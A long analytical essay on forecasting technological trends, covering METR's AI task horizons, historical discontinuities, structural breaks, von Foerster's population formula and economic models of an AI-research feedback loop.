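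The same problem had already appeared by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolating two and a half months from Opus 4.5 gives about 7 hours on the 2019 trend and 10 on the 2024 trend. The estimate was above both predictions, but its interval contained both, so it did not rule out either trend.

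Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has added some. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's new results on 20 November 2026, just as the one-year forecasts from Opus 4.5 reached their target date. But new tasks change what the horizon measures. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require a rule, set in advance, for which tasks count and what happens if METR revises its estimate for Opus 4.5.

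### Tests and ordinary work

The trend could also continue on METR's tasks but not in other work. METR chose tasks that a person new to the job could do and that a computer could mark. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially in METR's November results, but AI systems were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

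Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason not to take 93 hours to mean that AI can do more than two weeks of a researcher's ordinary work. The data are weaker evidence about the long-run growth rate, because they cover four months at one company and because people may give AI systems messier tasks as the systems improve.

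### The assumption that the process continues

Farmer and Lafond assume in their formula that the process behind the past data will continue, with the same drift and the same size of shocks. The range widens with lead time because shocks accumulate and the forecaster may have misjudged the past drift, but it doesn't widen further to allow for a change in the drift itself. The hindcasts partly account for such changes, because a few of the 53 records contain changes of trend, which made the measured errors larger. But this allows only for changes as large and as common as those in the sample.

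A close fit to past data doesn't remove this problem. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It didn't use an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no sign of slowing. As METR points out, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near.

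The process may also have already sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to the article. If that is right, a forecast based on even a perfect estimate of the old drift would underestimate progress, and the error formula would not account for this.

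## When a trend changes: kinds, frequency and effect on forecasts

A forecaster who wants to allow for a change in the growth rate needs to know how often trends change and how soon she could detect a change.

### Four kinds of change

Trends can change in several ways. A quantity can jump to a new level and then grow at its old rate. It can also start growing faster or slower than before. Or it can level off as its growth slows towards zero, usually because it is approaching a limit.

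Hyperbolic growth speeds up by its own law. In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. In the simplest hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself. If N is the quantity and C a constant, then

dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N = C/(T − t)

where t is the time and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The rule never changes, so hyperbolic growth is not strictly a change of trend, but someone who fits an exponential to it will think that the trend keeps speeding up. No real quantity can become infinite, so every hyperbolic trend has to end before T.

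A few data points can't show which of these is happening. Suppose an index, measured to the nearest whole number, reads 10, 11, 12, 14 and 17 in five successive years. Each of the following explanations gives exactly those readings, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Explanation | 1 year later | 2 years later | 4 years later | 6 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 11% a year, plus a one-off jump of 12% in the last year | 19 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
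| Growth of 10% a year, then 18% after the third reading | 20 | 23 | 33 | 45 |
| An S-shaped rise from 9 to a ceiling of 29 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 28 |
| Hyperbolic growth, infinite just over six years after the last reading | 20 | 25 | 48 | 1,010 |

Another year of data would barely help tell the four explanations apart, since three of them predict 20. Even growth of 14% a year with no change in trend would miss only two of the five readings, by one unit each. A forecaster with a series this short needs other evidence, such as what caused the recent growth.

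### How often trends jump

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends (38 elsewhere in the article). The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a quantity that had been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years' progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

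Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin, when 1950s theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30. AI Impacts called a jump clear if the earlier trend was steady enough for the new point to lie outside any plausible continuation of it. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century, and 20 had a jump of ten years or more, clear or not.

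These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward and searching online for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes, so they call their result a loose upper bound (AI Impacts, 2019).

The rate per year also depends on how you count the years. Averaged over the trends, clear jumps of more than a century came at a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade. But some trends include thousands of years with little data, and most of the jumps the researchers found came after 1800. A forecaster who wants a rate for the present should probably start with a higher figure than the average, then lower it to allow for how AI Impacts chose its trends.

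Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and assumed a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. For a technology that has a big jump at some point, he put the chance at about 1% a year, because the average wait was 88 years from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later. Multiplying this by a rounded 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump gives about 0.1% a year for technologies in general.

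Sempere's estimate matches AI Impacts' average, but this is weak evidence that either is right. He mostly read encyclopedia entries instead of collecting data, and he guessed the figure of one third. The average wait also leaves out technologies whose first big jump hasn't happened yet. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, clear jump to 30%, but said he hadn't done this in a principled way.

Neither study was designed to count changes in growth rate, which matter more for forecasts of the pace of AI progress. In a quick check, Grace found that the growth rate changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years after it.

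In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one change of rate coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that anyone who sees a jump should therefore expect more fast progress. This seems right, but the 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more. Unless the rate changed several times in each of these trends, most jumps didn't begin a new rate. Part of the link also comes from how AI Impacts measured jumps. When a trend speeds up sharply, the first reading after the change will be far ahead of the old trend and so will count as a jump.

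Jumps were much more common in trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A builder can improve one feature greatly by giving up others. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knew of was about one mile. But the shells were small, and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city.

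The study included two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs and error rates in image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The image recognition record covered only two years before the advance that the researchers were testing, so it could hardly have shown whether that advance was such a jump.

### A ship that was 400 years early, or 11

The size of a jump depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 had roughly six times the volume of the next largest ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest British warships, using records that begin in 1637. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity.

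But the warships' tonnage had been growing at an increasing rate, and a hyperbolic curve fits it better. AI Impacts found that 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in roughly a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early. Even a larger ship built at the same time could not have been earlier than that, because the curve reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869.

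The hyperbolic curve makes the *Great Eastern*'s jump almost disappear, but it would have predicted later ships very badly, since no ship was longer until 1899. Other ships took 41 years to catch up, so a forecaster could also call the *Great Eastern* about 40 years early. *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere's own study of the ship, measures it by length. Depending on the method, the ship was 11, 40 or 400 years early. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic, and it lost money for years.

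An extreme result can also come from a trend that the forecaster wasn't watching. Until 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft. The record was 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, flew at around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile's speed was about 500 years ahead of the trend, and at least 100 years ahead.

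Any missile that could cross the Atlantic had to break the record by an enormous margin. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots, some 24 times that of the airliner.

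Rockets had been improving quickly for years before they could cross the Atlantic. Germany's V-2 of 1944 had a range of about 320 kilometres, which by the same formula means a horizontal speed of over 2,400 knots. That was much faster than any aeroplane, but the V-2 didn't count towards the transatlantic record because it could not fly that far. As Grace points out, someone who watched rockets as well as planes could have predicted the jump.

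Aeroplanes had overtaken ships in much the same way. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. Planes got faster for 16 years before one could fly the Atlantic nonstop, and that plane was about four times as fast as the best liner.

A faster trend can also take over without any threshold. Suppose an established technology holds the record at 100 and improves by 2% a year, while a new technology stands at 10 and improves by 25% a year. The new technology takes the record after about 11 years, and from then on the record rises by 25% a year. Both technologies have improved at a constant rate, but a plot of the record alone will show a sudden change of trend.

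A forecaster should therefore look for newer methods that are behind but improving faster. There are usually several, though, and most of them stall. Supersonic airliners and airships, for example, both improved quickly for a time before stalling.

### Forecasts that met a change

American energy use grew by about 3.5% a year between 1950 and 1973, from about 35 to about 76 quadrillion British thermal units. At that rate it would have reached about 190 quadrillion in 2000, but it reached only about 99 quadrillion.

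In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and its price roughly quadrupled within months. A second price shock followed at the end of the decade. Businesses and households found ways to use less energy, and the country used slightly less in 1983 than in 1973. In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Most forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 were too high, and actual use was at the very bottom of the range forecast in the 1970s. The forecasters were also much too sure of their figures, and they did not foresee how much more efficient the economy could become in response to high prices.

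The embargo was hard to predict, but that doesn't excuse the errors in later forecasts. In *Forecasting* (1978), William Ascher examined American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that the core assumptions mattered more than the sophistication of the method. Forecasters often relied on outdated assumptions, which he called assumption drag.

Some forecasts of the American population in the 1940s missed a change in trend. Birth rates had fallen for generations by the 1930s, and some demographers expected the population to level off at around 165 million. Births rose sharply after the Second World War, and the population passed that figure in the mid-1950s. Demographers could see the rise in the statistics as it happened, but at first they could reasonably think that couples were only having children they had put off during the war.

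Assumption drag can therefore affect even careful forecasters. A forecaster who sees a few unusual years doesn't know whether they are the start of a new trend. She may also get her assumptions from specialists in another field, whose figures are already a few years old when she uses them.

The cost of reading DNA fell much faster after 2007 than its earlier trend implied. The National Human Genome Research Institute, an American government body, has tracked this cost at the laboratories it funds. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7.1 million in October 2007, halving about every 20 months. If that trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011. It actually cost about $7,700, because the laboratories had switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

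A forecaster in October 2011 might have dropped the old trend and extrapolated from the previous four years, when the cost of sequencing a genome had halved about every five months. She would have predicted a cost of about $8 in October 2015, but the actual cost was about $1,250. Her forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 150, while a forecast made in 2007 from the old trend was too high by a factor of nearly 170.

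Companies had been selling the new machines since about 2005, so people in the field had some warning that costs would fall faster. This warning would have helped them predict the direction of the change, but not how far costs would fall or when the decline would slow again.

### The population formula of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic formula for world population:

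N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958, which typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The formula becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The statistical margin on the date was 5.5 years either way.

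Von Foerster and his colleagues had another reason to trust the curve besides its close fit. They claimed that Charlemagne, using only the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimate seemed to become more stable as data accumulated, as forecasters hope to see in a hindcast.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
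|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

The last figure is an estimate from two sources. Meanwhile's *Globe*, a website that republishes World Bank data, gives a world population of 8.22 billion for 2025, growing 0.9% a year. *Mais da metade da população mundial vive em apenas 7 países* (Souza, 2026), a Brazilian news report, gives 8.25 billion for October 2025, based on United Nations projections. Both imply about 8.3 billion on the day.

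The formula looked good for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that the formula did better than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s.

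Writers disagree about when world population departed from hyperbolic growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the departure a few years after 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap became evident in the late 1970s. IBTimes UK gives 1993, and Yakovenko, who fits a slightly different hyperbola, gives 2000.

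Most of this disagreement disappears if we separate the growth rate from the total. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth was faster than that in the 1960s, when it peaked at a little over 2%, but it fell below the formula's rate by the late 1970s. Population was so far ahead of the curve by then that the total did not drop below it until the mid-1990s. For about fifteen years, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was working, although growth had already stopped following it.

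Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't believe that the population would become infinite. They wanted governments to cut the birth rate by about half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their formula can therefore be read as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted, much as the International Energy Agency presented its solar projections as scenarios. But the formula included nothing about why people have children, which weakens this defence. Nobody could have used it to predict that birth rates would fall without much of the coercion that people in 1960 thought necessary.

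A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. Yakovenko added a term that prevents the population from becoming infinite, and the new curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well. On this curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. According to World Bank figures, population passed 8.23 billion during 2025 and was still growing by 0.9% a year.

His longer data also suggest that growth followed the steep hyperbola only after about 1700. Before then, he finds slow exponential growth until about 3000 BC and somewhat faster growth afterwards. Von Foerster's team fitted the hyperbola to two thousand years, so their curve described only about the last three hundred of them.

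### Why forecasts fail after a break

Economists call a lasting change in the process behind a series a structural break. In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) and other work, Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that unexpected shifts in the average or the trend cause most of the serious failures of economic forecasts. A model can describe the causes of the past data correctly and still fail, because it keeps predicting a return to an average that no longer applies. A simpler method that doesn't model causes may then forecast better.

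Suppose a quantity varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, for twenty years, and then the average moves to 120. A forecaster who predicts the average of all past data will be about 20 too low in the first year. After four years at the new level, she will still predict only about 103, because most of her data come from before the change. Someone who always predicts "the same as last year" also misses by about 20 in the first year, but after that misses only by the usual year-to-year variation.

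This second forecaster pays for it in quiet times. He treats each year's random variation as if it were permanent, so his error combines last year's variation with next year's. If σ is the standard deviation and δ the size of the shift, the expected squared errors after the first year are:

- for the old average, δ² + σ²
- for "no change", 2σ²

So forecasting "no change" is more accurate if the shift is larger than σ, and less accurate if the shift is smaller or never happens. In the example, the "no change" forecaster's typical error is about 7 (the square root of 2 × 5²). The first forecaster's typical error would be 5 without the shift and about 21 after it.

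The same trade-off applies to growth rates. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of solar panels falls by about 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, with shocks of about 0.15. A forecaster who wants to adapt quickly might assume that next year's change will equal last year's. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the price will rise in about one year in four by chance alone. After such a year, she will predict another rise, although the long-run trend hasn't changed.

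She could average the last few changes instead. Shocks give an average over k years an error of 0.15/√k, so after a break it beats the old rate only if the growth rate has changed by more than that. Suppose solar progress sped up by half, from 0.10 a year to 0.15. With five years of new data, the averaging error is 0.067, more than the change of 0.05, so she would do better to keep the old rate. The two methods would be equally accurate after nine years. She would need 36 years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend had changed, because only then would the change be twice the error. A much larger change, such as the one in DNA sequencing, shows up within a year or two.

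Clements and Hendry suggest some compromises, such as adding all or part of the latest error to the next forecast. A forecaster can also average a slow method and a fast one. These remedies shorten the time that forecasts are wrong after a break, but they don't help the forecaster see it coming. For that, she needs a reason from outside the series to expect a break, such as a rocket that is getting faster every year.

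### Two changes in economic growth

The largest changes in growth rate are those of the whole economy, but there have been very few of them. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes economic history as a series of steady growth rates with fairly sudden changes between them. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up by a factor of about 280 the first time and about 60 the second.

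If a third change were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In each earlier mode, the economy doubled about eight times, growing a few hundredfold, before the next mode began. Eight doublings at the industrial rate take about 120 years, which is why Hanson thought a new mode might appear within the next century. He said the data only weakly suggested this.

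Two past changes are too few for a numerical forecast of the next. The usual formula for predicting a third value from two, applied to the logarithms of 280 and 60, gives a 95% range from a huge slowdown to a speed-up of about three billion times. The formula assumes that the changes follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, but two cases would be uninformative under any other reasonable assumption too.

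The same history can also be read without any sudden changes. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world economic output between the years 1 and 1973 followed a single curve of the form C/(T − t)². On this view, growth sped up gradually as the economy got larger, and industry was part of that process instead of a new mode. Growth has slowed since 1973, and a slowdown also ended the hyperbolic trend in population. This counts against the hyperbola as a forecast, while Hanson's steady industrial rate has held up better. But a forecaster can't use either account to predict when the next change will come, because Hanson's is based on only two intervals and the hyperbola has already failed.

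### A bend in an AI index

Epoch AI has reported a change of trend in AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. A model gets credit for solving problems that other models tend to fail, so the score has no maximum and can keep rising after the best systems have mastered the older tests, rather than jumping and then stopping at 100%.

Epoch fitted the record scores with a single straight line, and also with two straight lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit. The two lines fitted better. They met in April 2024, after which the record rose about 15 points a year instead of about 8, or about 90% faster.

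Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit is evidence of a change only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. This is harder to judge when the researcher chooses the date after seeing the data, because some date in any noisy series will look like a turning point. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test must then be. In a common version, the test statistic for a change in one quantity at a date fixed beforehand must reach about 3.8 for significance at the 5% level. If the researcher searches most of the series for the best date, it must reach nearly 9.

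The model can also represent a change only as a bend in the trend, not as a jump. If AI had made a single large jump in 2024 and then returned to its old pace, two joined lines would still have fitted better than one, and the second line would have looked steep for a while. Later results make this less likely. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, or 28 points over two years. The old pace of 8 points a year would have produced 16, so a single jump would have had to account for the other 12, equal to a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

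The units are a more serious worry. Growth of 15 points a year is faster than growth of 8 only if a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Whether it does depends on the statistical model and on which tests went into the index. Fithian found a similar problem in METR's tasks, where one stretch of the scale was unusually easy to cross. Still, METR's task time horizon, which uses different tasks and a different scale, also seems to have grown faster since about 2024. The two measures cover many of the same models, so they aren't independent, but a quirk in how the scales were built would be unlikely to make growth appear to speed up at about the same time in both.

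The trend sped up at roughly the time when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. This is a plausible cause, and if it is the right one, the change is more like the arrival of new sequencing machines than like hyperbolic growth. The DNA sequencing record would then be a reason not to assume that the faster rate will last. Epoch's first analysis used data up to December 2025, about twenty months after the change, and a forecaster who waited for it would have used the old rate throughout that time.

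## Automated research as a cause of a change in trend

DNA sequencing became cheaper much faster once laboratories bought new machines, but sequencing machines don't design better sequencing machines. AI systems that do AI research could help build better AI systems, which would then do more research, so their effect on the pace of progress could grow over time. This possibility gives forecasters a reason beyond the past data to expect a change in trend, and they can estimate roughly how strong the effect would have to be to cause one.

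### How the loop speeds up or fades

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed number of computers. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

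Economists write the same idea as an equation. If S is software efficiency, R is research input and g is the growth rate of S, then

g ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done. It is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better.

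Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

g ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

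Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long. If λ is 0.7 instead, each takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long. The table gives the total time for several doublings if the first takes six months, which is Forethought's rough estimate of the recent pace.

| Doublings completed | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
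|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 23 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| 10 | 35 months | 60 months | 15 years |
| 20 | 43 months | 120 months | 136 years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, any number of doublings fits into about 46 months, because 6/(1 − 0.87) is about 46. This is hyperbolic growth, like the 1960 formula for world population, and it can't continue for the full 46 months for much the same reason. A fixed set of computers can do only so much useful work, however good the software. Developers also need time to train and test each new system. As software approaches its limits, r has to fall below 1, and each doubling then takes longer than the one before.

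Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought thinks they are probably well above the first systems that could automate AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests much more efficient learning is possible. This is a reason to think a speed-up could last for a while, but we can't use it to estimate how long.

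The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87. Forethought sets λ at 1 and β at about 1.43, so it also gets a different result for r = 0.7, with each doubling taking 1.35 times as long as the last.

Even a loop that fades could change the trend dramatically at first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up, when AI researchers first take over, separately from r. If the sheer number of AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with Forethought's figures for r = 0.7. Software efficiency would rise about 30-fold in ten months, and a forecaster watching the data then might well take this for runaway progress.

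### Estimates of r

People can estimate r before AI systems take over research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research input that produced it. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. This works only if both have been growing steadily.

Researchers at Epoch AI made such estimates for several fields, using the number of researchers as a measure of research input. Forethought reports these central values:

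| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this estimate because it leaves out both some improvements made after the main training and new abilities that don't appear as savings in computation. Including either could double r. The resulting range is about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of computers. These adjustments are judgements, and they are larger than the difference between the measured value and 1.

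In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

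These results are not fully independent. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both of Forethought's studies draw heavily on the same set of 2024 estimates. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research, since a field may attract less able people as it grows, or give each person much better equipment.

A value of r above 1 is not remarkable in itself. Davidson's earlier estimate for computer hardware was about 7, yet hardware progress didn't run away, because faster chips did little of the research that produced the next ones. So r describes what would happen if research input rose in proportion to software efficiency, but whether it would rise that much is a harder question.

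### Whether experiments need more computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If they already have more ideas than they can test, adding researchers won't help much.

How much it helps depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, and AI systems then multiply the labour by 100 while the number of computers stays the same:

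| How easily labour replaces computing power | Research output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2) | 16 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 4.6 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies, using two models. In their main model, labour replaces computing power easily. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, σ is about zero, meaning labour can hardly replace computing power at all. Their data were too limited to show which model was right.

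Even the moderate case, which Ho and Whitfill discuss in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, could stop the loop. An automatically generated summary of their article gives annual growth rates, apparently logarithmic, of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for computing power. If labour were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and r falls to about 0.96. With the number of computers fixed, only the labour third of research input would grow as software improved, so the figure to compare with 1 would be 0.96/3, or about 0.3, and the loop would fade quickly.

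Forethought's main reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers. If a training run needs half the computation, for example, they can do twice as many. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate to large systems. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With plenty of AI labour, researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and work more on improvements that need little computation.

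This reply is convincing if small experiments are a good guide to what works in the largest systems. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Some results carry over from very small models, but others may appear only at full scale.

The historical data are also hard to interpret because software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the improvements may have worked only because computers were getting bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, AI would soon stop improving too, however many researchers worked on the algorithms. Past estimates of r would then be a poor guide to a world with a fixed number of computers. Forecasts based on Moore's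 law have the same weakness, since the trend may depend on steady growth in production.

In practice, companies would probably keep buying computers, so a feedback loop that would fade with a fixed amount of hardware might continue as they add more. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, which would make the change in trend more gradual.

### Work that AI systems can't do yet

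Besides computing power, the work that AI systems can't do could also limit the speed of research. If AI systems did 90% of research work instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest, research would go only ten times as fast. Running more copies of the same AI systems wouldn't help, because people would still be doing the remaining 10%. To double that speed, AI systems would have to learn to do half of the remaining work.

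*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models the difference between gains in efficiency, which let a given number of computers supply more AI research, and gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Both come from better technology, but the model gives each its own exponent because one might improve much faster than the other. The model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments, so its results can't show whether those bottlenecks would stop the feedback loop.

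AI help could also be concentrated in one part of the work and produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they eliminated all the computation in that process, the training run would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, such as in making existing models run faster.

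Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that a run can last three months or more. If each generation of AI systems took that long to train, the doublings in the first table could not keep getting shorter. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, or improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody has shown how much time these methods can save.

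### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They supported it with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objected most strongly to the shape of one curve.

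One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's task time horizon until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With their central estimates, the first doubling took 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting length. It takes about 28 months to grow from the model's starting point of 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, and about 45 months if it starts at a nanosecond. An AI system with a nanosecond horizon, which could do nothing useful, would therefore reach a working month only about a year and a half later than the best systems of 2025.

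The forecasters added automated research separately from the shape of the curve. To justify the shape, they argued that long tasks need few skills beyond those for medium-length ones, so going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, because a year-long project takes experience and there are far fewer examples of such projects to learn from. The forecasters also pointed to the recent speed-up in METR's data, but many different curves would fit that equally well.

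To demonstrate this, titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but the time horizon reached infinity by 2030 on one curve and was a few months at that date on the other.

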